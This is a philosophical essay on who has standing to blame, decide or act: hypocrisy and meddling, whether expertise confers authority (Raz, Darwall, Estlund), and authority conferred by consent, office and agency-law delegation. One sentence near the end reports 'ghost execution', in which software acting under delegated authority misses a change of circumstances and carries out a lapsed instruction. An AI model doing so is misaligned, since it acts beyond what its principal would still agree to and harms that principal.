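Ian keeps interrupting his partner, Ira, and two of his friends, Keegan and Julius, notice. Ian could perhaps tell either friend to mind his own business. Keegan treats his own partner the same way, so Ian can also ask who Keegan is to blame him. If both friends keep quiet, Julius may still be rightly indignant in private, but in Todd's view Keegan isn't entitled even to the feeling. The rule against meddling restricts what people may say, while hypocrisy undermines even unspoken blame.

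Keegan lacks commitment to the values that condemn Ian's behaviour. Commitment here requires at least endorsing a value as genuine and having some motivation to act on it. Todd then turns to complicity, which the political philosopher G. A. Cohen had treated as a separate way to lose standing. Steffen, a Nazi camp commander, orders a soldier named Thomas to inspect the fence and sound the alarm if he sees prisoners escaping. Thomas does so, and the prisoners die. Steffen can't blame him. Jonas is a commander who secretly opposes the regime and saves whom he can. He gives Thomas the same order to keep up appearances, but chooses him as the man most likely to let the prisoners go. If Thomas sounds the alarm, it seems that Jonas can blame him. Both commanders gave the order, so the order alone can't be why Steffen lacks standing, and it matters instead as evidence of what he cares about.

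In King's counterexample, Charlie takes Linus, who is trying to lose weight, to a restaurant next to a superb ice cream shop, then scolds him for having a scoop. King thinks Charlie may have done nothing wrong but is still badly placed to complain. Todd replies that Linus is accusing Charlie of not caring enough about the diet. That fits the speech King gives Linus, but not the rest of the example, in which Charlie may believe that Linus needs to confront temptation, which is one way of caring about the diet. If Charlie still seems badly placed to scold him, involvement matters for its own sake, though perhaps only a little. Philosophers raise the same difficulty about a state that punishes crimes it helped to cause.

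Fritz and Miller (2018), in *Hypocrisy and the Standing to Blame*, explain the hypocrite's failing differently. Jeff and Kate have both cheated on the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and Jeff reproaches Kate. He could blame her despite his own cheating if he were equally ready to blame himself. A hypocrite has broken a norm and is disposed to blame others, but not himself, for breaking it, with no good reason for the difference. He thereby implicitly rejects the equality of persons. That equality gives each person the right to blame others, and whoever rejects the ground of a right forfeits the right, unless it is one that nobody can lose. Fritz and Miller compare the hypocrite to a son who disowns his parents and comes back years later to demand his inheritance.

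The argument depends mostly on the step from rejecting equality to forfeiting the right to blame. A bigot rejects the equality of persons far more thoroughly than Jeff does, yet he keeps his right to a fair trial. Fritz and Miller could say that nobody can lose that right, but then they need a reason to think people can lose the right to blame.

The two accounts agree about many people. Nina, for example, lies often, out of weakness, and hates herself for it. She is committed to honesty and makes no exception for herself, so on both accounts she has the standing to blame other liars. On both accounts, a reformed hypocrite can also regain that standing. Todd discusses a man who left his wife and baby at 25 to see the world. At 45 he is devoted to them, and he is indignant at a young man who is doing what he once did. He may blame the young man, though he can't claim to find such behaviour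 incomprehensible.

They seem to disagree about Olivia, who blames herself and everyone else for lying but adores Paige too much ever to blame her. Fritz and Miller accept that Olivia loses the standing to blame other people for lying, because she too denies that the norm applies to everyone equally. If standing depends on commitment to the norm, she presumably keeps it, since she values honesty and tries to live by it. It is easier to believe that she keeps it. A stranger who has lied to Olivia can say that she is unfair to let Paige off, but it is hard to see why her unfairness should release him from answering her.

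Meddling raises another problem, because people often don't know beforehand whether something is their business. Snedegar (2024), in *Meddlesome blame and negotiating standing*, suggests that "mind your own business" sometimes sets a new boundary rather than reporting an existing one. Privacy, intimacy and respect for victims are reasons to give the people involved considerable say over who may blame whom. When Ian tells Julius to stay out of it, he may be proposing that friends not comment on how the couple talk to each other.

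If that is right, some statements about standing are moves in a negotiation, and there may be no answer to whether Julius had standing until the negotiation ends. But the moves should not all count equally. Ian, who is doing the interrupting, has an obvious motive for keeping critics out. If respect for victims is one of the reasons for the boundary, Ira should have at least as much say as Ian in where it is drawn.

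### Whether there is any such thing

Zane's criticism of Emeko was true, and Emeko might have learned as much from it as from the same criticism by a faithful husband. Fritz and Miller quote and try to answer an argument by the philosopher Macalester Bell that builds on this thought. Bell argues that blame can teach the person at fault and move him to do better, even when the blamer is corrupt. Hypocrisy is a vice, but so are meanness, pettiness and arrogance, and nobody says that an arrogant person lacks the standing to blame. Bell also worries that if people couldn't blame others for the kinds of wrong they had done themselves, hardly anyone could blame anyone for lying.

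King explains why people talk about standing anyway. According to *Why Does Possessing Standing to Blame Matter?* (Yaure 2025), King thinks a charge of hypocrisy or meddling shows at most that the blame was unjustified, given all the reasons in the circumstances, and not that the blamer lacks a right. If a friend who is always late scolds you for being late once, you call her a hypocrite to make her attend to her own habit, which matters more than your lapse. Together, these arguments make a strong case that we don't need an additional status called standing, because we can already say that some true things are wrong to say and that some speakers are easy to ignore.

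Fritz and Miller reply that Bell confuses the value of blame with the right to it. Good consequences are a reason to blame, but they don't show that the blamer had the right. Arrogance differs from hypocrisy because an arrogant person may judge himself by the same norms as everyone else. Nor does their condition silence nearly everybody, since it disqualifies people for exempting themselves, not for having done wrong. The distinction between value and right is sound, but it won't persuade a sceptic who doubts that such a right exists.

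A referee of Todd's paper suggested that there may be nothing wrong with Keegan's indignation at Ian, and that his only fault is feeling none at himself. Todd answers with the example of a colleague who annoys you by never replying to emails on time and never reproaching himself for it. One day he complains that you were slow to answer him, and this annoys you further, although his failure to blame himself is no worse than before. Todd concludes that the complaint itself must be objectionable. A sceptic could accept this and still say that the complaint was merely galling.

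Yaure offers a compromise in which standing matters only as evidence of whether the blame is accurate and in proportion. Suppose a man tells the married couple next door which of them was at fault for not putting the rubbish out. If they reply "None of your business", they may be pointing out that he doesn't know how they divide their chores. Or suppose someone who regularly berates waiters, and feels no remorse, condemns you for doing it once. If his habit calls for no remorse, he can't consistently demand remorse for your single outburst. On this view, a challenge to standing continues the conversation about the original wrong and helps the parties understand it.

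To test the idea, Yaure imagines cases in which the blame is accurate and proportionate but the blamer breaks one of the usual conditions. In one, a passenger who is a dangerous driver tells you off for taking a corner so fast that you nearly hit the barrier. In another, a politics student who is an expert on a foreign party criticises its leader online for treating a member unfairly. The blame doesn't seem clearly inappropriate in either case, and Yaure infers that standing doesn't separately affect whether blame is appropriate.

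These cases favour the theory, because the passenger's own life was in danger and party leaders expect criticism from strangers. A fairer test would be the neighbour on the porch, if he had learned through thin walls exactly how the couple divide their chores and his rebuke were correct and mild. The couple could still tell him that it was none of his business. Yaure would say, correctly, that they have nothing more to teach him about the rubbish, but they may just want him to stay out of their marriage. Snedegar's account of boundaries explains why they can tell him to.

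The sceptic's two substitutes for standing also fail to match it. Whether a listener may set a remark aside is a different question from whether the speaker should have made it, and from whether the listener can get away with ignoring it. If Kimiko had confronted Emeko at his father's funeral, she might have been wrong to speak then and there, but he would still have owed her an answer, which he didn't owe Zane. And a manager can easily ignore a shy junior employee who reports bullying, but she has no business doing so.

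All of this is consistent with a true criticism staying true, whoever makes it. On Herstein and Malcai's account, Emeko may disregard Zane's reproach as a reason to answer to Zane, but everything that made the affair wrong is still a reason for Emeko to make amends to Kimiko. The sceptics are right that "who are you to say so?" is often an evasion, and it is always an evasion when someone uses it to avoid facing the facts, and not just to avoid answering the speaker.

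Their arguments also concern blame, where the case for standing is weakest because blame succeeds without it and the harm is often slight. Nobody could explain the bartender's failure by saying that his words were tactless or easy to ignore. Under the general rule that Liau describes, a stranger who sues for money you owe me can't enforce the debt, even if it is genuine. A sceptic about Zane has no reason to doubt that the stranger lacks something, or that Williams did.

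## The view that those who judge best should decide

A passenger has a heart attack in the middle of a flight. A doctor on board can't carry out the resuscitation himself, but he can tell the woman in the next seat how to do it. Viehoff (2016), in *Authority and Expertise*, uses an example like this to argue that she ought to do what the doctor says, and to do it because he says it. She has a duty to save a life when it requires little sacrifice, and following his orders is the best way to do so. Nobody appointed the doctor and she never agreed to obey him, so he seems to be in charge because he knows best.

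If that is right, competence can sometimes settle whose place it is to decide, which the cases of the psychologist and the ear surgeon seemed to rule out. Joseph Raz's theory of authority is the best-known defence of this idea. Owens, in *What Is the Problem with Authority?*, quotes Raz's remark that authority "removes the decision from one person to another", so a theory of how people acquire authority is also a theory of when a decision passes to somebody else.

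### Raz's thesis

Raz calls his main claim the *normal justification thesis*. McBride (2011), in *Darwall Versus Raz on Practical Authority*, quotes the original wording from Raz's 1986 book. Under this thesis, one person normally has authority over another if the other person is likely to follow the reasons that already apply to him better by accepting the first person's directives as binding, and trying to follow them, than by trying to follow those reasons directly. The word "normally" matters because Raz doesn't treat the thesis as strictly necessary or sufficient for authority. He calls the whole theory the *service conception*, since on his view an authority exists to help people act on reasons they already have.

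A driver has reasons to arrive on time and reasons not to kill anyone. Over the years she will probably balance them better by keeping to the posted speed limits than by judging for herself how fast is safe on each stretch. Star and Delmas (2011), in *Three Conceptions of Practical Authority*, use speed limits to explain what Raz calls a *pre-emptive* reason. The limit gives the driver a reason to go no faster, and it also replaces some of the reasons she would otherwise have weighed.

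The replacement is essential to the theory. Placani (2021), in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, compares it to the legal doctrine that the parties to a case can't reopen it once a competent court has decided it. Ideally, the authority has already weighed the considerations on each side. If the driver weighs them again alongside the limit, she counts them twice and brings back the errors that the limit was meant to prevent. If the limit is 50 and she thinks 70 would be safe, splitting the difference means driving at 60, which is ten miles an hour too fast wherever the limit is right.

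Some theorists, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, think instead that directives are just very weighty reasons. Their view easily explains why the driver may break the limit to get a dying man to hospital. Raz can explain this too, because a directive replaces only the reasons within its scope, and even a trivial reason outside that scope still counts. For example, a manager's instruction may exclude an employee's thought that another task would be more efficient, but not the thought that the assigned one is dangerous.

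Under this theory, authority also varies by matter and by person. The doctor on the plane has authority over how to resuscitate the patient but not over how the woman should spend her savings. If she were a cardiologist, she might do no better by obeying him, and then he would have no authority over her. Raz's thesis therefore defines each domain by comparing how well two people would act.

The philosopher Robert Paul Wolff argued that people must always act on their own judgement of right and wrong and so can never have a duty to obey. Raz replies that someone who follows an authority still uses her own judgement to decide whom to follow, just as she does when she takes advice. Kirby (2017), in *The Service Conception*, points out that this reply requires her to believe that the authority meets Raz's conditions. Other parts of Raz's work suggest that a government can have authority even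 over people who don't believe it meets them. Kirby thinks Raz has to choose between his reply to Wolff and this view of government.

### Decisions to take for oneself

Hardly anyone thinks a matchmaker may tell a woman whom to marry, even if he would choose a better husband than she would and she would therefore do better by treating his directives as binding. Raz can agree, because he adds an *independence condition*, under which an authority has power over a matter only if, on that matter, it is better for people to act on the right reasons than to decide for themselves without its help. The condition rules out authority over matters, such as whom to marry, where deciding for oneself is more important than deciding well.

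Kirby traces the condition to Raz's idea of autonomy. People partly create what is valuable in their lives by taking on projects, commitments and relationships, and they can't do this if somebody else makes all the choices. Placani illustrates the condition with a yacht club whose board bans inflatable water toys from the marina. A member who doesn't care about water toys loses nothing by leaving the decision to the board. If deciding about them herself were an important exercise of her autonomy, the board might not have authority over her on that point, even if its rule were good.

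Placani objects that the two values may have no common measure. If a member can't say whether better management of the marina is worth more or less than deciding for herself, she can't say whether the board has authority over her. This is a serious problem for Raz because he holds that people must be able to know who has authority over them. The objection matters less in clear cases, such as the water toys and the marriage.

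Raz's condition raises a further problem because it is about deciding *for oneself*. It matters that the woman chooses her own husband, and the matchmaker can't complain that he loses autonomy if she does. Something must already make the choice hers, and it can't be better judgment, because she doesn't judge better than he does. Raz could plausibly say that the choice is hers because it will shape her life, but this appeals to her stake in the matter or her rights over herself, not to her competence.

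Raz's theory assumes that people have standing to decide their own conduct, and explains when that changes. It does not explain why they have that standing, or permit anyone to act on another person. Suppose Williams knew so much more than Mohr about ears that she would have done better to obey him. At most, he could then have told her to consent to the second operation, but he still could not have operated without her consent.

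### Advice and commands

Stephen Darwall, a philosopher who has argued with Raz in several articles, denies that better results can give anyone authority, even where the independence condition holds. In an example McBride quotes, Darwall imagines that he has good prudential reason to save for retirement and would save best by simply following a financial expert's directives. Raz's thesis seems to imply that she has authority over him. But it seems clear that she can only tell him what he should do, not order him to do it. He would be foolish to ignore her, but he wouldn't be failing in any duty to obey her.

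Darwall (2011), in *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption*, concludes that better results are the wrong kind of reason for authority. A reason is of the wrong kind when it supports having an attitude without making the attitude correct. If somebody offers you a thousand pounds to believe that the earth is flat, you have a reason to want the belief but no evidence for it. Likewise, the benefits of treating a financial expert as an authority are a reason to treat her as one, but they don't make her one. On Darwall's view, authority requires a relationship in which people are accountable to one another. If someone is standing on your foot, you can demand that he get off and blame him if he doesn't, even if your judgment is no better than his.

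Star and Delmas describe Darwall's theory of authority as circular. He explains authority, valid demands, accountability and the reasons that demands create in terms of one another. He accepts the circle and holds that nothing outside it can establish authority. This leaves open why one person should have more authority than another. Peter (2019), in *Legitimate Political Authority and Expertise*, quotes his answer that everyone starts with the same basic authority to make demands, and that unequal authority needs a justification nobody could reasonably reject.

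Raz agrees that the financial expert has no authority, but he denies that his thesis gives her any. Once she has named a fund, Darwall should believe it is the right one because she is an expert. He then knows as well as she does where to put his money, so he gains nothing by treating her words as an order. McBride finds two principles in this reply. The first is that the thesis gives no authority on a particular question if the instruction itself leaves both people knowing the same thing. The second is that an authority must know better than the subject, and the subject must be able to know that it does. Raz still gives expertise a role in authority, but only alongside something else, such as a need to coordinate or to draw a precise line where the reasons leave a vague one.

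This reply protects the thesis but weakens the view that competence confers authority. When the doctor says "press here", the woman beside him also learns where to press, so by Raz's reasoning he seems to be giving advice. If she ignores him, she wrongs the patient rather than the doctor. Viehoff himself says that the doctor's order gives her a reason only because she already has a reason to save the patient. The doctor may still have some authority during the emergency when she has to act faster than she can form beliefs, or if several people are helping and must act together. But his authority would then come partly from the need for speed or coordination.

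Peter thinks Darwall goes too far in rejecting expertise as a ground of authority. She notes that Darwall and Raz agree that expertise alone isn't sufficient for authority. But she disagrees with Darwall's view that we can't be accountable to experts, arguing that we can deserve blame for a belief if we ignored readily available evidence, so we may also deserve blame for failing to do what we should have known we had reason to do.

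Peter separates commands from advice using a distinction from the philosopher David Enoch. If you remind someone that it is his grandmother's birthday, you point out a reason he already had to call her. If you step onto a crossing, you change the situation, and drivers' general reason to stop for pedestrians now applies to you. Peter says an expert's directive has authority if it *triggers* a reason in the second way. The financial expert's advice doesn't, because nobody has a general reason to do whatever experts say. But all drivers have a reason to keep to the same side of the road, and a directive to keep left settles which side that is.

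The driving example supports authority better than it supports expertise. Choosing left over right requires no knowledge of traffic, and the directive works because other drivers will follow it. According to Star and Delmas, Raz similarly thinks that a political authority can hardly be legitimate unless people obey it, since much of its value lies in coordinating them. An air traffic controller fits Peter's account better, because pilots all need to follow one plan, and it has to come from someone who can see where the aircraft are. But even the best-informed person in the tower has no authority if the pilots are following someone else's instructions.

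### Rule by the knowledgeable

In politics, the view that those who judge best should decide becomes an argument for what David Estlund calls *epistocracy*, or rule by the knowledgeable. Lippert-Rasmussen (2012), in *Estlund on Epistocracy*, sets it out in four steps:

1. Answers to political questions can be true or false.
2. Only a small elite knows the true answers.
3. If there are true answers, the people who know them should rule.
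4. So the elite should rule.

Many democrats deny that some political decisions are better than others, and say that politics is a matter of preference. Others deny that some people are better at making these decisions, and say that political knowledge is spread evenly. As Viehoff observes, both replies conflict with what people usually assume when they criticise a minister or choose between candidates.

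Estlund accepts the first two steps for the sake of argument but rejects the third. In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority* (2009), he calls it a fallacy to infer authority from expertise and sums up his reply in a question: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Answering it requires a premise that connects knowing best with being in charge. Even a doctor's right to treat a patient, he says, comes mainly from the patient's consent.

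In an exchange with the economist Bryan Caplan on Cato Unbound, an online magazine, Estlund considers the premise that whoever knows best what should be done may make laws and enforce them. If so, we would only need to decide whether Catholicism was true to know whether Catholics had a right to rule, and if Catholics were powerful enough, only they would need to decide. Estlund thinks this refutes the premise, and he says that the argument for their rule gets no better if you replace "Catholics" with "economists".

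Estlund proposes instead that expertise can justify political authority only if the claim to expertise is acceptable to all *qualified* points of view. A view can be mistaken and still qualify, so an atheist's objection to Catholic rule counts even if the Pope is right about God. Some views, such as the belief that one race may rule the others, don't qualify because objections that depend on them have no moral weight. Estlund conjectures that no division of citizens into those who know and those who don't would meet this condition. Educated people may know more economics, for example, but one could reasonably suspect that they share some other trait that distorts their moral judgement.

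Caplan argues in Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* that Estlund's appeal to qualified views comes close to being circular. Caplan regards the average American's economic views as at least moderately crazy and vicious, so he could say that they don't qualify. If Estlund counts them as reasonable because many people hold them, he has made popularity the standard and assumed what he set out to prove. The challenge is fair, because Estlund needs a standard for qualified views that doesn't depend on whether they are true or popular, and he admits that drawing the boundary will take work. But Caplan has only attacked the proposed replacement for the original premise that those who judge best should decide. He remarks that "because I know best" is a better answer than "because there are more of us", but this doesn't give a reason to accept that premise.

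Estlund still thinks competence matters in politics. If fairness were all that mattered, we could replace elections with a coin toss, which treats everyone equally because nobody can influence the result. His model is the jury. A jury's verdict binds the jailer even when it is wrong, partly because trials tend somewhat toward the right answer, and people with very different views can agree that they do. The procedure must be more accurate than chance, but it needn't be the most accurate one available.

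Lippert-Rasmussen argues that Estlund's test doesn't block every argument for epistocracy, and that Estlund overlooks some plausible versions of it. He rejects the third step for his own reason, that who decides can affect which options are available. Suppose a town needs flood defences. Residents would give up part of their gardens for a wall if their elected council asked them to, but not if a board of engineers did. The engineers would pick the best scheme that didn't use the gardens. The council might pick only the second-best scheme that did, but the town could still end up better protected.

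So greater expertise doesn't always justify greater authority. But the argument doesn't apply where both bodies would face the same options, and it doesn't challenge the standard of better results. If the engineers could get the gardens too, the residents couldn't use Lippert-Rasmussen's argument to object to them, but they could still use Estlund's to ask who put the engineers in charge.

### Recognising the expert

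Viehoff tries to defeat epistocracy without Estlund's test. Suppose, as Raz does, that expertise can give someone authority because it benefits the people who obey. It benefits them by compensating for their own poor judgement, but they need judgement to work out whom to obey. If they are as bad at recognising experts as at answering the original question, obeying the people they pick brings back the fault it was meant to correct. Viehoff therefore holds that expertise gives someone authority only if people are more reliable at identifying the expert than at judging the matter themselves. They usually need to be much more reliable, since the expert also makes mistakes.

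Simple arithmetic suggests that this is too strict. Suppose you answer yes-or-no questions correctly 60 per cent of the time, and a true expert does so 90 per cent of the time. You pick out the expert with probability *p*, and otherwise you follow a pretender who is right with probability *q*. Your chance of getting the right answer is then

0.9*p* + *q*(1 − *p*)

and obedience helps only if this is more than 0.6. If pretenders are always wrong, you need to pick out the expert more than two thirds of the time, as Viehoff's condition would lead you to expect. If pretenders merely guess, *q* is 0.5, and it is enough to pick her out more than a quarter of the time. The condition is therefore only as strict as Viehoff says if following the wrong person is very costly. In politics it can be, because a false expert with power may use it for his own ends.

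Viehoff's other condition is harder to avoid. Political authority covers more or less everyone in a territory, so most citizens must have reason to obey the same expert. They also need an expert in morality, since laws settle what people must do, all things considered. The doctor on the plane, by contrast, didn't need to know whether the woman had a duty to help. You can judge a shoemaker without being able to make shoes, because you can feel whether the shoes fit. But you can judge someone's record on moral questions only by your own considered moral views. Where those views differ, citizens will pick different experts, and no expert will have authority over the whole community. Citizens may agree more easily on who is impartial, but too many people are impartial for that to single anyone out.

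Citizens might instead follow an expert without knowing that she is one, as children benefit from obeying their parents just because these are their parents. Viehoff doubts that this would last in politics. If people obeyed anyone with a certain mark, such as a title, the money and admiration that came with it would attract people without the expertise. Citizens who had never known why the mark mattered could not tell when it had stopped being a reliable sign of expertise.

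This argument depends on what citizens can actually recognise, so unlike Estlund's reply, it doesn't need a list of qualified views. It also doesn't assume that people are equals, and Viehoff remarks that it would apply even in a society of slaveholders. But it rests on facts that could change. If citizens came to agree on most moral questions, they might also be able to agree on an expert, and those who think epistocracy would still be wrong would need another argument.

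Peter thinks expertise can justify even fewer decisions. On questions such as abortion, climate change and social services, both the facts and the values are hard to establish, and people can reasonably dispute what the experts say. If authority always required expertise, no government could make a legitimate decision on such questions. She thinks that where expertise is lacking, authority can rest on people's accountability to one another. For example, two people who can't tell which of them is right may still appoint an arbitrator and hold each other to the result.

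Voters can still prefer able candidates. Viehoff distinguishes two claims: that people must obey experts because they are experts, and that experts should fill offices whose authority has some other source, such as the need for coordination. He rejects the first claim for politics and accepts a weak form of the second, that competence is one reason among others to give someone an office. Citizens who obey whoever holds the office benefit from an able holder even if they can't tell that she is able. If the office goes to the less able candidate by mistake, its authority belongs to him and not to his abler rival.

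## The view that standing is conferred by consent, office or delegation

On the view that standing is conferred, all standing comes from someone entitled to give it. The less able candidate who gets an office by mistake may still use its powers, because the people entitled to fill it chose him. Williams could operate on Mohr's right ear because Mohr had agreed, and Austin's impostor couldn't name the ship because nobody had chosen him to do so. On this view, disputes about standing are questions about what people said and did, which are often easier to answer than questions about who judges best.

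### Consent, appointment and delegation

A patient who agrees to an injection keeps her right against being touched and makes a limited exception to it for the nurse. Manson, in *The Scope of Consent*, calls the power to do this "radically discretionary", because people may consent for good reasons, for bad ones or on a whim. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, a capable patient may also change her mind, even if she has agreed several times before.

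Manson contrasts the patient with an official who decides whether people may build new homes. The official's power attaches to her role, so anyone else in that role could use it, and she must apply set criteria about sites and materials. The body that appoints someone to such a role need not have the role's powers itself. The US president, for example, appoints federal judges with the Senate's approval but cannot decide their cases.

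A person who delegates gets someone else to act on her behalf. *Understanding Agency* (Leow 2019) defines an agent in law as someone with a power to exercise at least one of the principal's powers. A surgeon who operates with a patient's consent exercises none of the patient's powers, but a sister the patient has named to make her medical decisions can consent in her place. A delegate may have very little to decide. *Proxy Responsibility* (Garcia-Godinez 2026) gives the example of a jury foreperson, who has standing to announce the verdict but not to change it.

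Delegation usually creates duties as well as permission. In an example from *Authority, Delegation, and Plans* (Adamo, 2023), you ask a friend to organise your birthday party. If she accepts, she may act for you and owes it to you to get the party organised. But her permission might not depend on her acceptance. Leow, in *Clarifying mutual consent's role in agency law*, argues that a principal can authorise an agent unilaterally, so the friend might be able to book a hall for you before she has agreed to do anything.

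### The limits of a grant

A grant of standing covers a limited domain, and someone can break any one of its limits while keeping to the others. Suppose a baker authorises her assistant, Tom, to buy flour from Hill's mill before the end of November for the Christmas baking. If Tom buys the flour from another mill, he exceeds his authority even if he keeps to the other terms.

| Limit | What the baker allows | How Tom could break only this limit |
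|---|---|---|
| Matter | Flour | He buys sugar |
| Act | Buying | He sells the mill some old flour to help pay for the Christmas baking |
| Other party | Hill's mill | He buys from another mill |
| Time | Until 30 November | He buys on 3 December |
| Purpose | The Christmas baking | He buys flour for his brother's restaurant |

Tom might get a good price every time and still have acted outside his domain. A breach of purpose is the hardest to notice, because the purchase for his brother looks like a proper one to the mill. Manson discusses biobanks, which store blood and other samples for research. A donor can permit studies that nobody has thought of yet without permitting the biobank to sell her data or pass it to the police or an insurance company.

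The purpose of a grant of authority can also widen it. UNIDROIT's *Authority of Agents*, a set of model rules from an intergovernmental institute for private law, lets an agent do whatever is necessary in the circumstances to achieve that purpose. In one of its examples, a shipmaster has ten days to deliver a cargo, but damage forces the ship into port with three days' sailing left. He may transfer the cargo to another ship, although the owner never mentioned this.

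People leave most limits on their consent unstated. Manson imagines a man who asks a woman for a kiss, hears her say yes, runs out of the room and comes back a week later to collect it. She set no time limit, but she presumably didn't consent to a kiss a week later. Manson argues that the scope of consent depends on what the person giving it intends to permit, against a background of norms about what requires consent. A patient who agrees to give blood needn't know that the syringe was made in Scotland, because no norm requires the patient's consent to where a syringe was made.

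But suppose she has a phobia of Scottish things and doesn't mention it, though she easily could. If consent is purely a state of mind, the nurse who uses the syringe wrongs her, perhaps blamelessly. If it is an act of communication, like a promise, the nurse does not wrong her. Manson leaves this dispute open. In a book also titled *The Scope of Consent*, Dougherty (2021) argues that the scope depends on certain evidence about how to interpret the consent. His view makes it easier for the nurse to know what she is permitted to do, but the patient may have permitted something she never meant to allow.

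### How a grant ends

A grant can lapse when its time runs out or its task is finished, and whoever made it can usually revoke it sooner. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), an influential summary of American law, a principal's death ends the agent's permission, and a principal can revoke it even after agreeing not to. In both cases, the permission ends only once the agent has notice. A power given as security is an exception. For example, a lender may have the power to sell a borrower's land if the borrower doesn't repay the loan. The borrower normally can't revoke this power, because it exists to protect the lender.

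Appointments can be harder to undo. A US president can't dismiss a federal judge for a ruling he dislikes, even if he appointed her. Some permission can also outlast the grant it came from. Under UNIDROIT's rules, an agent who has bought perishable goods and then learns that the principal has died can still store or resell them to prevent a loss.

An instruction can remain unrevoked after its purpose has gone. Suppose a baker has given Tom a written instruction to buy flour, which runs until the end of November. On 10 November a fire closes the bakery for the winter, but the baker is in hospital and hasn't withdrawn the instruction. Under the American rules, an agent's permission ends when circumstances should lead him to conclude that the principal would no longer agree to the act. Tom therefore may not buy the flour, even though nobody has told him to stop. Software can miss such a change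 and act anyway, which Bucci, Caballero and Karp call "ghost execution" in *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems*.

Under this rule, Tom has to work out what the baker would agree to, not what would be best for her, and if he can reach her he should ask her directly. If there had been no fire, he could not have treated the instruction as lapsed just because he thought she baked too many cakes.

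### The law of agency

In agency law, the word "authority" means authorisation, not power over other people.

An agent has *actual authority* if he reasonably believes, from what the principal has said or done, that she wants him to act as he does. He then has both a liberty to make the deal and a power to bind her by it. In another of UNIDROIT's examples, an agent has permission to buy a certain quantity of grain up to a certain price, but buys more at a higher price. The contract binds neither the principal nor the agent. Unless the principal approves the deal afterwards, the agent must compensate the seller for the lost bargain. But he owes nothing if the seller knew, or should have known, that the agent was exceeding his permission.

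*Apparent authority* protects outsiders who can't see what the principal has privately agreed with the agent. The principal must have given the outsider reason to believe that the agent has permission. As Open Casebook's *Apparent Authority* (2025) explains, apparent authority depends on the outsider's reasonable belief, whereas actual authority depends on the agent's. In UNIDROIT's example, a branch manager hires a construction company to redecorate the branch without permission. Her employer must honour the contract because branch managers can normally make such contracts. If a junior employee hires the same company, the employer isn't bound, and the company can't claim damages from the employee either, because it should have known that the employee lacked permission.

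Apparent authority often decides real disputes, according to Oxford Law Blogs (2025), partly because outsiders may lack the facts they need to prove that the agent had actual permission. The branch manager had the power to bind her employer but, like Hohfeld's landowner, not the liberty to use it, because she had a duty to her employer not to hire the company. A defender of the conferral view can deny that such cases show standing without a grant, and say that the law is protecting an innocent outsider, not deciding that the contract was the manager's to make.

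A principal can also approve an unauthorised act afterwards, which lawyers call *ratification*. The law then treats the act as if the agent had had permission from the start. Paying the bill can be enough to ratify a purchase. Under UNIDROIT's rules, the outsider can refuse a partial ratification and, if he didn't know the agent lacked authority, can withdraw before the principal ratifies. A principal also can't ratify just anyone's acts. The American Law Institute's *Ninth Circuit Cites Restatement Third Agency* describes a case about an unlawful text message in which a US court held that the defendants couldn't ratify the act of a company that wasn't their agent.

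DeMott, in *Ratification*, finds the doctrine useful in practice but "somewhat ragged" in theory. The doctrine is easier to understand if ratification changes the legal effects of a past act without changing what was true at the time. Suppose Mohr had been delighted with the operation on her left ear and had told Williams so. She might have given up any complaint against him, but he would still have lacked her permission when he operated.

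The final rule is that agents generally can't hand their task to someone else. *De Bussche v Alt*, an English judgement of 1878 quoted by TheNigeriaLawyer, gives the principle as *delegatus non potest delegare*, or "a delegate cannot delegate". The principal may have chosen an agent for his own judgement, and he can't make her accept someone else's. He may delegate if she permits it, either expressly or by implication. UNIDROIT gives the example of a Chinese museum that asks a London dealer to buy a particular Greek pot at an auction in Germany. The dealer may send a German sub-agent to bid for it. If the museum has instead left him to choose the pot, he must make the purchase himself, because the museum is relying on his expertise.

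### A chain of three

Suppose a company lets a manager spend £10,000 on its office. She lets her assistant spend £2,000 of it, and he tells a contractor to spend £5,000 on a new kitchen and send the company the bill.

The manager can spend up to £10,000 on the office if whoever gave her permission on the company's behalf was entitled to commit that much money.

The assistant's permission is valid only if the manager was entitled to delegate part of her task. The company might have forbidden this, or might have wanted her to choose every item herself. If it said nothing, UNIDROIT's rules let her delegate purchases that nobody could reasonably expect her to make herself. The assistant can then spend up to £2,000 on the office.

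The instruction to the contractor is not valid. The assistant doesn't need special permission to hire a contractor, since that is an ordinary way to spend an office budget, but £5,000 exceeds his £2,000 limit. The manager's authority to spend £5,000 doesn't change this, because a sub-agent's act must fall within both the principal's grant to the agent and the agent's grant to the sub-agent. The order doesn't bind the company even for the first £2,000, because the contractor agreed to one job at one price and, as in the grain example, the whole contract fails to bind the principal. A separate order for £1,500 of shelves would have been valid.

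In general, if each person in a chain has leave to delegate, and the successive grants set spending limits of *g*₁, *g*₂, …, *g*ₙ, the most that the last person may spend is

min(*g*₁, *g*₂, …, *g*ₙ)

If a company lets a manager spend £10,000 and she lets an assistant spend £2,000, the assistant's limit in pounds is min(10,000, 2,000) = 2,000. A further grant can lower this limit but can't raise it. Other kinds of limits also combine. If the company allows only furniture and the manager adds a June deadline, the assistant may buy only furniture and only before the deadline. The formula doesn't cover running totals. If the manager gave six assistants £2,000 each, every grant would be below her limit, but once five of them had spent their money, the sixth would have nothing left to spend.

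A grant can shrink but not grow because each person passes on part of what they received. If the assistant could pass on more, he could commit the company to spending that nobody entitled to decide had accepted. The appointment of judges is not an exception, because the president doesn't pass on any power of his own to decide cases. Combining permissions from different sources is not an exception either. If the company had separately given the assistant £3,000 for kitchens, he could have added that to the first sum and ordered the kitchen.

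Even without such a second grant, the company may have to pay. The manager could ratify the order if she had £5,000 left in her own budget, but she would need the company's approval if the kitchen cost £12,000. The contractor could also rely on apparent authority if the company itself, and not just the assistant, had led him to believe that the assistant could place such orders. If neither applies, the contractor can claim only against the assistant, and he loses even that claim if he should have known that such a junior employee couldn't order a kitchen.

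### Who authorised the first authoriser?

A manager's permission comes from the company's directors, who get theirs under its founding documents, which have legal force under a statute passed by a legislature. If everyone who gives standing must have received it from someone else, the chain never ends; otherwise, somebody has standing that nobody gave. The chain can't be circular either, because two strangers can't acquire the right to sell your house by authorising each other.

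A company faces the same problem on a small scale. It can express its will only through the people who act for it, so it can't appoint the first of them itself. Legal rules and the company's founders have to supply that first agent. Leow therefore treats this limitation as a separate ground for an agent's power, alongside the principal's expression of will and the need to protect the principal's interests.

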